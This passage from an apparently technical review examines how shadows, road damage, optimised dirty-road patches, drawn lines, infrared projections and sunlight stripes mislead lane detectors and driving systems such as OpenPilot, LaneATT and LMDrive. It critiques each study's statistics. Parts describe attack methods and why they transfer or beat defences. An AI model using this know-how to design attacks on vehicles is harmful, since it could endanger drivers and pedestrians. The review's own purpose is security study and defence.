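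The percentage also counts frames, not drives. At 20 frames a second, 2.5 seconds covers 50 frames, so a single swerve can make about 50 consecutive frames count as failures. The 92.31% comes from only two road-damage scenes, with five drives each. It is also odd that road damage produced the striking result here, since it was the mildest group in the image tests. Small errors may grow as the car moves, or the team may have happened to pick two severe scenes. A high clean failure rate would explain the result equally well.

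OpenPilot has also changed since the 2024 test. Version 0.10 includes a driving model trained end to end on real driving data and simulation, according to *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, a post on the developer's blog. The 2024 result may not hold for this version.

Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software, drove a similar set of scenes. It stops when it meets a lane line, so Zhang and colleagues counted stops instead of sideways movement. Apollo stopped in six of the eight scenes, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 40% to over 90%. If two of the scenes again showed traffic, up to two of the stops may have been correct, since a self-driving car should stop for a pedestrian in its path. The test is consistent with false lines halting Apollo, but it doesn't establish much more.

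The LMDrive test is better evidence because it has a clean baseline. LMDrive, a vision-language driving model, combines camera images with text and controls the car directly instead of first returning lane lines. The team again ran eight scenes five times each and used the same sideways criterion. In a scene with a railing's shadow, the car hit the roadside.

Only one of the two failure rates fits this design. Eight scenes with five runs each make 40 runs, and 77.5% of 40 is 31, but 11.25% of 40 is 4.5. The team may have driven each clean scene ten times, since nine failures in 80 runs would give 11.25%, or they may have counted frames, as they did for OpenPilot. This discrepancy is too small to explain the gap between the rates. A more serious limit is that repeated runs of one scene tend to have similar results, so the effective sample size is closer to eight than to 40.

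The sideways criterion can also penalise good driving. Human drivers move away from oncoming vehicles, as *Empirical Performance Evaluation* notes, and anyone giving a cyclist room would easily exceed 0.285 metres. Even if two of LMDrive's eight scenes showed traffic and all ten of those runs counted as failures for this reason, there would still be 21 failures in the other 30 runs, or 70%. LMDrive evidently drives worse in these scenes, although eight scenes can't show how often that would happen on ordinary roads.

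### Model cars on a table-top road

For the physical test, Zhang and colleagues rebuilt four LanEvil routes as a table-top model that included straights, bends and mixed conditions. They used adjustable overhead lighting to produce shadows and textured patches to simulate road damage. A run succeeded if the car finished the route without a collision.

The JetBot is a small two-wheeled robot with one camera. The team gave it a LaneATT detector and a simple steering rule. The software finds the lane centre in the camera image twice a second. If the centre lies in the middle fifth of the image, the car drives straight on; otherwise it turns. The paper describes the car turning right when the lane centre is on the left, which would take it away from the lane. This is presumably an error in the description, since the car finished 80% of its clean runs.

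Under such a rule, a small error can change the steering while a larger one doesn't. If a shadow moves the detected lane centre from 59% to 61% of the image width, the car switches from driving straight to turning. If it moves the centre from 41% to 59%, the car keeps driving straight. One bad frame affects OpenPilot less because it has memory between frames and steering limits.

The fall in completion rate from 80% to 22.5% is compatible with LaneATT's loss of only a few points on images, because a small rise in serious errors is enough to ruin most runs. Suppose a route takes 100 steering decisions and any one fatal decision ends the run. An 80% completion rate then corresponds to a fatal decision about 0.2% of the time, and a 22.5% rate to about 1.5%.

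The LIMO car has four wheels, a lidar and a depth camera, and steers more like a real vehicle. It used Dolphins, a vision-language model for driving, and a language model that helped turn general commands into control signals. Its completion rate fell by 47.5 percentage points, against 57.5 for the JetBot. Its relative drop was larger (83% against 72%) because it completed fewer of the clean routes than the JetBot did. The cars also differ in hardware and steering, so it's unclear from these figures which type of model copes better with illusions.

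The results also don't separate shadow from road damage. Both illusions appeared on every route, and ten runs of each illusion per route would make 80 altered runs per car, but the results contain only 40. The paper also mentions reflections when it describes the JetBot's failures, although the set-up had none.

To check the model road, LanEvil compared 50 frames from matching positions in the simulator and on the table. LaneATT's accuracy was 71.1% in simulation and 69.6% on the table, and Dolphins' scores were similarly close. The table-top routes are therefore about as hard as the simulated ones, but this doesn't show that either resembles a real street.

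The model cars add real light, a real lens and real motion, and they show that an illusion can push a simple lane follower off course outside a simulator. But the JetBot moved at 0.2 metres per second, had no other traffic to deal with and crashed in a fifth of its clean runs. A production system that failed that often in good conditions would not be sold, so the completion rates can't be used to estimate the risk in traffic.

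### Asking driving models about the scene

LMDrive and the LIMO car show how vision-language models act. To measure what such models understand, Zhang and colleagues also put written questions to four of them: DriveLM, Dolphins, and two versions of OmniDrive named Omni-L and Omni-Q. The test works as follows:

1. The team cuts each scene video into three clips of six frames. For a road crack, for example, the clips show the car before the crack, on it and beside it. There are 465 clean clips and 1,131 altered ones.
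2. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, writes questions and reference answers from templates, and human experts correct them. The questions cover scene description, object recognition, lane recognition, object behaviour, motion reasoning and the right driving action.
3. Each model answers the same questions for the clean and altered versions of a scene.
4. ChatGPT rates how well each answer agrees in meaning with the reference. This is the GPT score. A separate language score rates the wording.

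Illusions lowered the GPT score by 2.03 points on average and the language score by 0.75. The next table shows the mean drops in GPT score, calculated from the four models' results, next to the accuracy drops of the seven lane detectors. The two scores measure different things, so only the order within each column can be compared.

| Group | Lane detectors, accuracy drop | Vision-language models, GPT score drop |
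|---|---|---|
| Road damage | 2.59 | 1.16 |
| Traffic obstruction | 2.96 | 3.26 |
| Shadow | 7.20 | 0.56 |
| Reflection | 6.95 | 2.85 |

The paper gives an average drop of 3.51 points for traffic obstruction, but the four drops in its table (4.24, 1.49, 3.89 and 3.42) average 3.26. It also mistakenly repeats the reflection results for Dolphins as that model's average. The mean drop for Dolphins across the four groups is 1.13 points, not 1.39, which brings the overall average drop to just under 2. Neither correction changes the order of the groups.

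The shadow group thus reduces lane detectors' accuracy the most but harms vision-language models the least. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the two types of model attend to different parts of the scene. That is possible, since a vision-language model receives six frames instead of one and may recognise a fence and infer that the dark stripes beside it are shadows.

The small drop may instead come from the scoring. A lane detector loses accuracy when it places a line 25 pixels too far left, but a vision-language model can answer "solid white line on the left, dashed line on the right" without knowing exactly where the lines are, and ChatGPT will mark the answer correct. Also, only one of the six question types is specifically about lanes. If each type had equal weight and shadows affected only the lane questions, a drop of 0.56 points overall would mean a drop of about 3.4 on those questions.

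The shared reference answers may also inflate the effect of traffic. Adding pedestrians to an empty road changes the correct answer to a question about which road users are present. If the reference answer still describes the empty road, a model that correctly mentions the pedestrians loses points. A shadow changes few correct answers, so this problem would hardly affect the shadow scores. The experts may have removed such questions, but the ranking in the table is what one would expect if they missed some.

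A small test of combined illusions also casts doubt on the idea that shadows are harmless to these models. DriveLM's GPT score fell by an average of 4.4 points on the three pairs that included shadow and 3.8 on the three that didn't. This is weak evidence, with only 20 clips per pair, but LMDrive's collision in the railing's shadow also suggests that shadows can do harm. Overall, the coarse score seems a better explanation than superior perception. Separate results for the lane questions would help to decide between the two, as would questions with a measurable answer, such as the distance to the left line.

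Absolute drops are misleading here as well. Zhang and colleagues call Dolphins the most robust of the four models, but its clean score is about 65, while the others score 83 to 86. Severity matters more than the choice of model. The average drop rises from 1.34 points at level 1 to 9.11 at level 5.

It is also unclear which LanEvil++ data the team used to train the models further before testing, because the question-answering part of LanEvil++ has only a test set. If the extra training used clips from that set, the scores are probably too high and the drops may be too small.

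The proposed defence raises similar doubts. It adds mixed images, as for lane detectors, and a text prefix tuned by a search to make the model attend to factors affecting the road. Together they raise the GPT score of DriveLM and Dolphins by 3.82 points, about twice the average drop the illusions caused in these two models. Reversing that drop would explain only about half the gain, so part of it must come from the models getting better at the benchmark's questions in general.

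### Wrong lines in production cars

Production cars sometimes follow the wrong line. In the most direct report about shadows, Zhang and colleagues drove a real car through a shadow with its driving assistance on and saw it steer noticeably off course. The report is anecdotal, because the car model was unreleased and a confidentiality agreement kept them from giving details.

*OpenLKA* (2025), a dataset of lane-keeping recordings mostly from Florida, has better-documented cases. On pale concrete with white lines, one car veered more than 0.8 metres to the left as a truck passed. Strong sunlight reflecting off the road led to wrong lane positions and erratic steering. Where a right-hand line forked towards an exit, the detection probability fell below 0.2 and the car drifted towards the exit.

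A case at a merge is closer to deception. The detection probabilities for both lines stayed stable, but the car moved to the right because its camera had picked up the wrong line and the lane seemed to change width suddenly. A low-confidence alarm would have missed this, though a check for sudden changes in lane width might have caught it.

The software that plans the car's path can sometimes make up for such mistakes. *Empirical Performance Evaluation* compares a Hyundai Ioniq 5, which drifted 0.4 metres at a merge even though it detected the lane clearly, with a Ford Mach-E that stayed centred at a fork where detection is error-prone. The paper suggests that the Ford may follow whichever line continues unchanged. If so, a false line on one side would affect the Ford less than its detector's output alone would suggest.

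These recordings don't show how often such errors occur. OpenLKA labels lane markings as missing, unclear or intact, and has no label for a feature that only looks like a line. False lines could therefore easily be missing from failure statistics based on these labels, which list faded markings among the main causes.

The dashboard is not a reliable warning either. *Silence Is Not Assurance* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) analysed 39,800 seconds of driving in 13 production vehicle models from the same dataset. The study had no record of when the lane was hard to perceive, so it compared three imperfect signals: the dashboard's lane status, the confidence of a separate vision system watching the same road, and the driver's steering. A statistical model used how often these signals agreed to estimate how often each was right.

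By this estimate, the dashboard showed "not detected" in only 47% of the seconds in which the markings were hard to perceive, while the separate system's confidence was low in 80% of them. When the dashboard showed "detected" while confidence was low and the driver was not in control, the car's position in the lane varied about 60% more over the next three seconds than when the two signals agreed.

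Yang and colleagues' method assumes that errors in the signals are independent, which is doubtful for two cameras facing the same glare or shadow. It also looks for lines that are hard to see. If both systems confidently detected a false line, they would agree, and the method would have little chance of detecting the error.

Work zones can have both old and new markings, which vehicles might confuse. SRF Consulting's *Steering the Future* describes tests for the Minnesota Department of Transportation with a Tesla Model Y, a Toyota Corolla, a Hyundai Elantra and a Volvo truck. On a closed track with temporary lines, lane shifts, and old lines that the team had removed or masked, all four did well and disengaged only momentarily. This is mildly reassuring, but the account gives no error rates, and the difficulty it mentions is losing sight of a line rather than following an old one. Volvo Cars'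 *Lane Keeping Aid limitations*, a page for owners, recommends switching the function off in demanding conditions, including where there are "sharp edges or lines other than the lane's side markings".

Consumer safety ratings could measure the problem, but the 655 tests of 28 vehicles in *Quantifying User Experience of Lane Support Systems*, by Deylen, Terrell and colleagues, include no misleading lines. The tests cover real solid and dashed lines, road edges, an S-bend and the force a driver needs to override the steering. Drivers had complained that their cars took over the steering or pushed them into danger, though the complaints don't show how often a false line caused this. Some of the cars with known complaints took more than 3.5 newton-metres of torque at the steering wheel to override. A driver whose car follows a shadow would have to apply that torque before the car left its lane.

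## Four detectors under optimised road markings

Unlike LanEvil, Sato and Chen's 2021 study searched for the markings that would do the most harm. It attacked SCNN, UFLD (which it calls UltraFast), LaneATT and PolyLaneNet, all trained on TuSimple's highway images. These detectors represent every family except the keypoint methods. None of them is near the top of today's rankings, but the study is still useful because it scored the same detectors both on the points they placed in images and on where they would have steered a car.

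### Three kinds of marking

The first attack uses a patch that looks like a stretch of dirty road. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) originally developed it against automated lane-centering systems. A computer search adjusts the grey stains on the patch until the detected lines shift to one side. The attacker has a complete copy of the detector, so they can calculate which changes would help. Limits on the colour and extent of the stains keep the patch looking ordinary.

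The second attack uses the same kind of patch, but the attacker can only submit images to the detector and look at the results, so the attack has to estimate from many trials what the first calculates directly. The third attack has the same restriction and searches for the most harmful single line to draw on the road.

All three searches tried to shift the average position of the detected lines to the left or right. The researchers inserted every marking into recorded images by computer, so the study doesn't test whether real paint, dirt or changing light would weaken the effect.

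### Scores on TuSimple images

For the image test, Sato and Chen picked 30 TuSimple clips at random and attacked each one once to the left and once to the right. They counted only the two lines of the ego lane, which lowered the scores even without an attack, most of all for PolyLaneNet, whose published accuracy is 88.62%.

| Detector | Clean accuracy | Full-access patch | Query-only patch | Drawn line |
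|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneATT | 94% | 51% | 87% | 78% |
| SCNN | 89% | 58% | 86% | 72% |
| UFLD | 87% | 36% | 83% | 58% |
| PolyLaneNet | 72% | 53% | 65% | 68% |

LaneATT scores highest under the query-only patch and the drawn line, and SCNN does under the full-access patch. Sato and Chen judge robustness by the score under attack and rank UFLD and PolyLaneNet last.

The drop in score suggests a different order. The full-access patch lowers PolyLaneNet's score by 19 points, SCNN's by 31, LaneATT's by 43 and UFLD's by 51. The drawn line lowers PolyLaneNet's score by only 4 points and every other detector's by at least 16. PolyLaneNet also has the smallest relative drop under both attacks, so its low scores under attack are largely due to its low scores without one.

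### Simulated steering on recorded highways

The second test used 20 highway drives from comma2k19, a public collection of recorded commutes. Each drive again had one attack to the left and one to the right, making 40 scenarios. For each image, OpenPilot's controller planned the steering from the detector's lines, and a simple model of a Toyota RAV4 calculated where the car would go at the original drive's speed. The program then warped the next recorded image to show the road from the new position.

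An attack succeeded if, within 2.5 seconds, the car moved more than 0.735 metres from the path it would have taken without the attack. This is the usual criterion for highway lanes. The table counts an attack as successful only if the car moved in the direction the attacker intended. The first results column gives the share of drives in which, without any attack, the car strayed more than 0.735 metres from the human driver's path.

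| Detector | Failures without attack | Full-access patch | Query-only patch | Drawn line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneATT | 20% | 78% | 53% | 90% |
| UFLD | 25% | 75% | 50% | 83% |
| SCNN | 30% | 78% | 43% | 58% |
| PolyLaneNet | 5% | 48% | 25% | 30% |

A drawn line steered LaneATT, the most accurate detector on clean images, off course in 36 scenarios, more than any other detector. It steered PolyLaneNet, the least accurate, off course in 12, the fewest. That difference is too large to be due to chance, but LaneATT and UFLD differ by only three scenarios. LaneATT, SCNN and UFLD are practically tied under the full-access patch, so LaneATT ranks last mostly because of the drawn-line results.

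Without an attack, each detector failed in between one and six of the 20 drives. Sato and Chen blame some of these failures on the simplified car model and on drivers who didn't keep to the middle of the lane. But all four detectors were tested with the same car model and the same drivers, so the differences between them must have another cause. Because the detectors failed so often without an attack, the attack rates are more useful for comparing them than for estimating the risk in a production car.

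### Why accuracy was a poor guide to steering

TuSimple's 20-pixel allowance covers a much greater width of road in the distance than near the car. Sato and Chen cropped the highway images so that the lane takes up 78% of the width, or about 1,000 of 1,280 pixels. If the lane is that wide at the bottom of the image, a 25-pixel error there is 9 centimetres on the road and counts as wrong. Further up, where the same lane is 100 pixels wide, a 15-pixel error is 54 centimetres and counts as correct.

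The shape of the error matters too. In one example with an attack to the left, SCNN and PolyLaneNet had similar accuracy (79% and 76%), but SCNN's lines curved sharply while PolyLaneNet's ran roughly parallel to the real ones. A controller that follows parallel lines keeps the car pointing down the road even if the lines are somewhat out of place.

A drawn line can also do harm that accuracy doesn't measure, because reporting extra lines doesn't lower the score. Suppose a detector finds both real lines and also reports the drawn one, 0.6 metres to the left of the car's centre. If the software then takes the nearest line on each side, the midpoint moves 0.6 metres to the right. This may partly explain why the drawn line left LaneATT with much higher accuracy than the full-access patch did (78% against 51%) but steered the car off course more often (90% against 78%).

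Sato and Chen overstate the contrast between their two tests when they call the results complete opposites, because LaneATT was already third of four on images under the full-access patch. The tests also used different roads, and the patch was 3.6 metres wide in one and 5.4 metres wide in the other. Sato's 2022 work on a driving-oriented metric removes these differences by measuring accuracy and steering on the same 100 one-second scenes, with the same full-access patch. Drift is the car's largest distance from the lane centre within the second. The last two columns show the results after the detectors were trained further on other comma2k19 images.

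| Detector | Accuracy under attack | Drift under attack | Accuracy, after extra training | Drift, after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneATT | 51% | 0.72 m | 51% | 0.71 m |
| UFLD | 60% | 0.58 m | 49% | 0.62 m |
| SCNN | 68% | 0.48 m | 67% | 0.52 m |
| PolyLaneNet | 59% | 0.38 m | 62% | 0.54 m |

With the original training, LaneATT has both the lowest accuracy and the largest drift. The accuracy and drift rankings differ mainly on PolyLaneNet, which is third by accuracy but drifts least. After the extra training, the two rankings differ only in the order of LaneATT and UFLD.

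Accuracy is less useful for predicting which scenes are dangerous. For each detector, Sato calculated the correlation between accuracy and drift across the 100 scenes. After the extra training, the correlations on clean scenes were between −0.32 and −0.65. These negative correlations mean that the two measures agree, because higher accuracy and lower drift are both better, although Sato interprets them as a conflict. Under attack, the correlations were between −0.09 and 0.14 and none was statistically significant, so how far the car would drift in an attacked scene could barely be predicted from the detector's accuracy there.

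### Explanations for the ranking

Sato and Chen's first explanation for LaneATT's weakness is that a drawn line is straight, so it may fit one of the detector's straight anchors almost perfectly. They couldn't check whether other anchor-based detectors had the same weakness, because LaneATT was the only one with public code at the time.

Their second explanation is overfitting. TuSimple's images are brighter than those from comma2k19 and have more contrast, so LaneATT may have come to depend on lines that stand out clearly. The extra training, a partial test of this idea, reduced LaneATT's drift on clean scenes from 0.21 to 0.14 metres but left its drift under attack almost unchanged. This is evidence against overfitting as the main cause, but the test used only the patch. The drawn line, which exposed LaneATT's weakness most clearly, might have given a different result.

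Sato and Chen suspect that a bias towards straight lines helped PolyLaneNet resist the attack. Most lines in its training data are straight, and so are most highways, so a detector with this bias will often be right and is hard to trick into predicting a curve. The effects of the extra training fit this explanation. PolyLaneNet's clean accuracy rose from 78% to 93%, but its drift under attack also rose, by 0.16 metres. This left it slightly less robust than SCNN, although the paper's text still calls it the most robust. Part of its resistance may have come from responding weakly to the image, which would be a drawback on a winding road.

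UFLD's weakness is harder to explain. In *WIP*, the 2022 workshop version of their study, Sato and Chen suggest that UFLD relies too much on local detail because it decides row by row, while SCNN may use more of the whole scene. But the paper on the driving-oriented metric, also from 2022, describes SCNN as less dependent on global information, and neither paper tests its explanation.

The workshop version also notes that two production systems used the detector families that better resisted the drawn line, with segmentation in the Tesla Model S and curve fitting in OpenPilot. Sato and Chen attribute this to careful design. Speed is at least as likely a reason in OpenPilot's case, since curve fitting needs so little computing power that the system runs on a device like a smartphone. Attacks had already succeeded against both systems. The dirty-road patch was developed on OpenPilot, and another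 team had misled a Model S with small stickers, though at an intersection without lane lines.

### Lines that transfer between detectors

An attacker can run the search on a different detector from the one in the target car. Sato and Chen tried each marking on all four detectors, this time counting a deviation in either direction as a success. For each detector, the table compares the markings from a search on that detector with the most successful of the four sets.

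| Detector | Drawn line, own search | Drawn line, best of four | Full-access patch, own search | Full-access patch, best of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneATT | 95% | 95% | 98% | 98% |
| UFLD | 93% | 93% | 90% | 93% |
| SCNN | 70% | 83% | 98% | 98% |
| PolyLaneNet | 48% | 90% | 78% | 88% |

Lines from the search on LaneATT steered PolyLaneNet off course in 90% of scenarios, compared with 48% for lines from the search on PolyLaneNet itself. The search on PolyLaneNet had therefore missed very harmful lines. Using each detector's highest rate from the four searches shrinks the range across detectors from 47 percentage points to 12, and SCNN replaces PolyLaneNet as the most resistant. Choosing the highest of four results exaggerates the rates a little, but not enough to explain PolyLaneNet's jump from 48% to 90%.

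PolyLaneNet's 30% in the steering test therefore mainly measures how well one search worked against it. The searches' shared objective may have suited it badly. For LaneATT, this objective weights each candidate line by its confidence, so the search can make progress by raising the confidence of a wrong candidate. For PolyLaneNet, the objective contains only the shapes of the curves. Published success rates, including those for the query-only patch, are lower bounds on what a better search could achieve. Sato and Chen think the patch's limits on colour and area make the search too hard without full access. Doubling the length of the search raised the patch's success against PolyLaneNet by one scenario, from 25% to 27.5%.

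One of the results for UFLD must be wrong. The query-only patch's success rate against it is 50% in the intended direction but 48% in either direction, and the rate for either direction can't be the lower one. The 2021 chart of transfer results gives 93% instead of 48%, which would be possible, but the workshop version changes the chart to 48%.

### Tests since 2022

Later experiments make the detector's family look less important. In *Highway Hijackers*, Blazevic, Toch and Basic (2024) attacked four segmentation models (SCNN, RESA, ERFNet and a plain ResNet-50) in the driving simulator MetaDrive. They generated a patch for each scene and drove through the scene again with the patch on the road. The attack succeeded in 98% of the scenes for ResNet-50, 67% for RESA, 48% for SCNN and 21% for ERFNet. These rates vary more within one family than the rates for Sato and Chen's full-access patch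 did across four. All the models except ERFNet, the most resistant, share the same base network.

The comparison has several weaknesses. Blazevic and colleagues counted only scenes that a model completed without an attack, so the scenes differed between models, and their search against SCNN was half as long as the others. They also counted an attack as a success if the model stopped detecting the lane for a fraction of a second. Every success against ResNet-50 and SCNN was of this kind and ended with the car stopped in its lane. Whether a sudden stop from 100 km/h is safer than a swerve depends on the traffic behind. ERFNet failed least often but had the largest deviation, at 2.71 metres, compared with 1.64 for RESA.

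*Securing the Lane* (2025) tests defences on the same four models. Random noise and training on attacked images both made the patches much less successful without lowering accuracy, while blurring helped little. A detector's resistance can thus change a good deal while its design and clean score stay the same, which is another reason not to treat the 2021 ranking as a ranking of detector families.

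Some newer evidence on LaneATT comes from outside simulation. In *Weaponizing Infrared Against Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Vehicles*, Ju, Woo and colleagues (2025) used infrared lasers to project false lines onto miniature tracks. Both LaneATT and LaneNet, an older segmentation detector, detected the false lines as real ones. This confirms that LaneATT can make this error with a real camera, but the test included no curve-fitting detector, so we can't tell from it whether LaneATT is unusually easy to fool.

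Some recent attacks on the newer detectors use methods other than road markings. *AdvLIM-LD* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used flickering LED light to disturb the camera as it recorded the image. Accuracy fell by an average of 74.64% across SCNN, LaneATT, the curve-fitting detector LSTR and GANet, and by an average of 55.37% when the attack was transferred from one type of detector to another. All four families are evidently vulnerable to some attack, but the light leaves no marking on the road, and the averages don't show which detector held up best. *Safety2Drive* (2025) attacked CLRNet only with noise added directly to the image and used its physical patches on object detectors. A 2024 attack on CLRerNet used selected patterns of sunlight, which are closer to a false line.

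None of these studies repeats the 2021 comparison on newer detectors, so whether its ranking still holds is unknown. The anchor explanation is most worth checking because CLRNet, CLRerNet and *GFSR* also start from candidate lines, like LaneATT. If straight candidates made LaneATT easy to mislead, some of the best detectors on CULane may share the weakness, though they refine their candidates far more, which might remove it. A fair test would train CLRNet, GANet and BezierLaneNet identically, run the same drawn-line search on each, and then test every resulting line on all three.

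Such a test would also have to include steering. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites work in which attacks that caused more than 70% misdetection had no effect on a complete driving system, because tracking, planning and control absorbed the errors. In contrast, the drawn line lowered LaneATT's accuracy on images by only 16 points but had a 90% success rate as an attack on steering.

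## Patterns of sunlight chosen to look like lane lines

Sunlight can produce a stripe that resembles a line drawn on the road but disappears by evening. In *Discovering New Shadow Patterns for Black-Box Attacks on Lane Detection*, Mohajer Ansari, Salarpour and colleagues (2024) studied "negative shadows", the bright stripes that appear inside a shadow where the sun shines through gaps in whatever casts it. The railings and power lines in LanEvil cast similar stripes by accident, but these researchers searched for stripe shapes that mislead lane detectors. Their study therefore falls between a chance resemblance and an ordinary attack. They revised the paper in November 2026, and its conclusion about defences changed.

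### Why a patch of sun can pass for paint

The brightness of a surface in an image is roughly the light falling on it multiplied by the share it reflects. Suppose that asphalt reflects 10% of the light and paint 40%, and that the shaded part of a road receives a quarter of full sunlight. Taking full sunlight as 1, the brightness values inside the shadow are:

- shaded asphalt: 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.025
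- real paint in the shade: 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.10
- bare asphalt in a stripe of sun: 1 × 0.10 = 0.10.

With these invented numbers, the sunlit stripe is exactly as bright as real paint beside it. If it is also long, narrow and roughly parallel to the road, it has most of the features a detector uses to recognise a lane line. But the stripe still has the texture of asphalt, and it merges with the sunlit road where the shadow ends. A person can often also see what is casting the shadow.

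### Three detectors of different design

The study tested three models. CLRerNet is an anchor-based detector. TwinLiteNet is a small segmentation network that marks lane lines and the drivable part of the road. HybridNets (Dat, Bao and Hung, 2022) was designed for several driving tasks at once and also finds vehicles.

In the original test, the researchers took four images from a simulated town, digitally added a stripe to each and compared the detectors' output before and after. A stripe counted as successful if it added enough lane pixels to the output to form a line. They repeated this for 7,979 stripe shapes, but four road scenes is a very small sample.

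Of the 2,000 shapes in the 2026 revision's results, TwinLiteNet accepted 403 as lane lines (20%), CLRerNet 263 (13%) and HybridNets 211 (11%). These counts directly measure how often a detector reports a line that isn't there, which neither CULane's shadow score nor LanEvil's accuracy does. Harmful shapes were also fairly common within the range tested. A stripe takes only a few numbers to describe, whereas the dirty-road patch required a search over the shading of a whole surface.

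The ranking of the three detectors is weak evidence about their designs. Dat and colleagues trained HybridNets on BDD100K, while Honda and Uchida trained CLRerNet on CULane, so different training images could explain the gap of only 52 shapes between the two detectors.

### Is shadow removal to blame?

Mohajer Ansari and colleagues attribute the errors to shadow removal, which is applied to the image before lane detection. They argue that this step relies too much on brightness. It removes dark shapes but leaves bright stripes, which the detector then mistakes for paint.

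This explanation depends on a shadow-removal step, which the tested detectors don't seem to use. The study cites the CLRerNet paper as an example of shadow removal, but in that paper Honda and Uchida only crop and resize the images at test time. The study also cites *CondLaneNet* (2021), which describes a different detector and mentions only resizing. Dat and colleagues resize the images for HybridNets and don't describe shadow removal either. Both CLRerNet and HybridNets do train on images with altered colours and brightness, which may teach a network to tolerate shade but doesn't remove shadows from the images it later receives.

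A working shadow remover should also make the stripes disappear. In the example above, it would brighten the shaded asphalt from 0.025 to 0.10, the same as the stripe, and leave no edge between them. The proposed explanation therefore requires that the system has a shadow remover and that the remover is faulty. The 2026 revision includes a test of contrast, but acknowledges that the test doesn't isolate a particular method of shadow removal.

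It seems more likely that the networks learned to look for long bright lines on a darker road, and that the stripes fit this description. An experiment with OpenPilot on a model road is consistent with this. The researchers lit the stripes with a lamp and moved the camera forward from a fixed starting point. OpenPilot took the stripes for lane lines after about 64 centimetres at 40 lux (a measure of the light reaching the surface), and after about 10 centimetres at 757 lux. Brighter stripes would be expected to mislead it sooner with or without shadow removal.

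### One stripe or two

In simulation, OpenPilot 0.9.5 drove a car through a left turn, past an oncoming vehicle and past a bus stop. In the most harmful combinations of scene, speed and stripes, though not in all combinations, every run ended off the road or in a collision. In the runs for which the researchers give times, the car left the road or collided between 0.42 and 2.23 seconds after it began to deviate. A driver with the usual assumed reaction time of 2.5 seconds would have reacted too late.

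In the simulation, two parallel stripes caused a violation but a single stripe did not. A plausible reason is the way lane centering works. If a false line replaces the real left line and lies 1 metre to its right, the midpoint of the lane moves by half a metre and the lane appears a metre narrower. If another false line replaces the right-hand line in the same way, the midpoint moves by a full metre and the lane regains its normal width. A check for sudden changes in lane width might therefore catch the single stripe but would miss the pair. This is only a rough account, because OpenPilot also uses a driving path that its network predicts directly.

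The sequence was similar in a test with a real car, a Honda Civic running OpenPilot, which drove through the stripes in a controlled area. The system first paired one stripe with a real line, then placed its path between the two stripes, and the car left its lane and hit cardboard barriers. This confirms that actual sunlight can mislead the system through a real camera. However, the marked lane was only 1.6 metres wide, narrower than the car, and a system built for ordinary lanes might abandon such a lane more readily.

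Image scores would differ little between one stripe and two. If a detector finds all four real lines in an image, its F1 is 1 with no false lines, 0.89 with one and 0.80 with two, while TuSimple accuracy stays at 100%. The second false line lowers F1 slightly less than the first, but the simulated car crashed or left the road only when the second was added.

### How often would chance produce a pair?

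If a dangerous scene usually requires two stripes, such scenes should occur by accident less often than the number of lane-like shadows suggests. How much less often depends on whether the stripes have a common cause. Suppose one sunny stretch of road in 1,000 has a stripe that a detector would accept as a lane line. If a second stripe appeared independently with the same probability, one stretch in a million would have both.

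But a railing has many parallel gaps, so where it casts one stripe it will probably cast others. To look like lane lines, two stripes must also lie about a lane's width apart. If that were true at one in 20 of these places, the pair would occur on one stretch in 20,000, fifty times as often as if the stripes were independent. All these numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have counted such pairs on real roads, but they show why squaring the probability of a single stripe could make pairs seem far rarer than they are.

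Accidental pairs of stripes would also recur, because the sun is in almost the same position at the same time on successive days. Cars passing a badly placed railing at that hour could all meet the same stripes. A single stripe did not mislead OpenPilot in these simulations, but that does not show that single stripes are reliably safe.

Worn paint may make such accidents more likely. Mohajer Ansari and colleagues report that the stripes work better on roads without real lane markings, where the detector has no other lines to detect. Neither LanEvil nor CULane tests worn paint and stripes together. A more useful test would vary the condition of the paint and the number and spacing of the stripes on the same road, then count how often the detector draws a line along a stripe.

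### Filtering the image and following lines over time

The 2024 version of the study recommended filtering the image before detection to even out the brightness and remove spots much brighter than their surroundings. This stopped the attack in 74% of cases for CLRerNet, 87% for TwinLiteNet and 100% for HybridNets. In the 2026 revision, image preprocessing helped little. The 2024 result may have depended on its small set of scenes, which came from the researchers' initial exploration of the attack.

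A brightness filter strong enough to erase the false stripe may also erase real lane lines, because paint in the shade can be as bright as the stripe. To tell them apart, the filter would have to use other cues, such as texture or the outline of the shadow, and so solve much the same problem as the detector.

Tracking lines over time did better, preventing between 58.5% and 68.0% of false acceptances. Tracking can help because a real line usually continues one that the car has been following, while a stripe begins abruptly at the edge of a shadow. But a stripe stays fixed to the road as the car moves, just as paint does, so a tracker may accept it after enough frames. A tracker that waits longer before accepting a line will also be slower to accept real ones after a junction. OpenPilot's network already carries information from one frame to the next, and the stripes still misled it.

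Benchmarks that score isolated frames can't measure the benefit of tracking lines across frames. LanEvil's recordings consist of consecutive frames, so testers could use them to measure how many false lines a tracker rejects and how many real ones it accepts late. Detailed road maps would provide another check. Mohajer Ansari and colleagues limit their claims to driver assistance partly because more automated cars can compare detected lines with a map.

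### What the human subjects noticed

In the study of human drivers, sixty people with driving licences watched simulated drives and pressed a key whenever something seemed wrong. The researchers told them the study was about different weather conditions, to keep them from looking for the stripes. The main result was that 83.6% did not notice the pattern.

The separate results are 80% on a clear day and 85% on a wet road, which average 82.5%. In the control video, a clear day without any stripes, 86% raised no alarm. All three figures average 83.7%, so the headline number probably includes the control video.

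On the clear day, 20% of viewers pressed the key during the video with stripes, and 14% pressed it during the control video without them. If all 60 watched both videos, the difference is about four people, which could easily be chance. The stripes may therefore have alarmed far fewer than 20% of viewers.

But viewers who raised no alarm may still have seen the stripes and correctly taken them for sunlight, which gave them no reason to press the key. The simulator's own driving program controlled the car, and if it kept to its lane, viewers had no swerve to react to. A driver at the wheel would feel the car begin to turn, though perhaps too late. The study supports the claim that the pattern looks ordinary, but it is much weaker evidence that drivers would fail to intervene.

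### When is a pattern natural?

Research on shadow attacks often uses the word "natural" for how a pattern looks or what it is made of. *Shadows can be Dangerous* (2022) attacked traffic sign recognition with shadows whose outlines a computer search had chosen, but its subtitle calls the shadow a natural phenomenon. *Shadows Aren't So Dangerous After All* (Wang, Mayor and colleagues, 2022) describes the same shadows as natural-looking.

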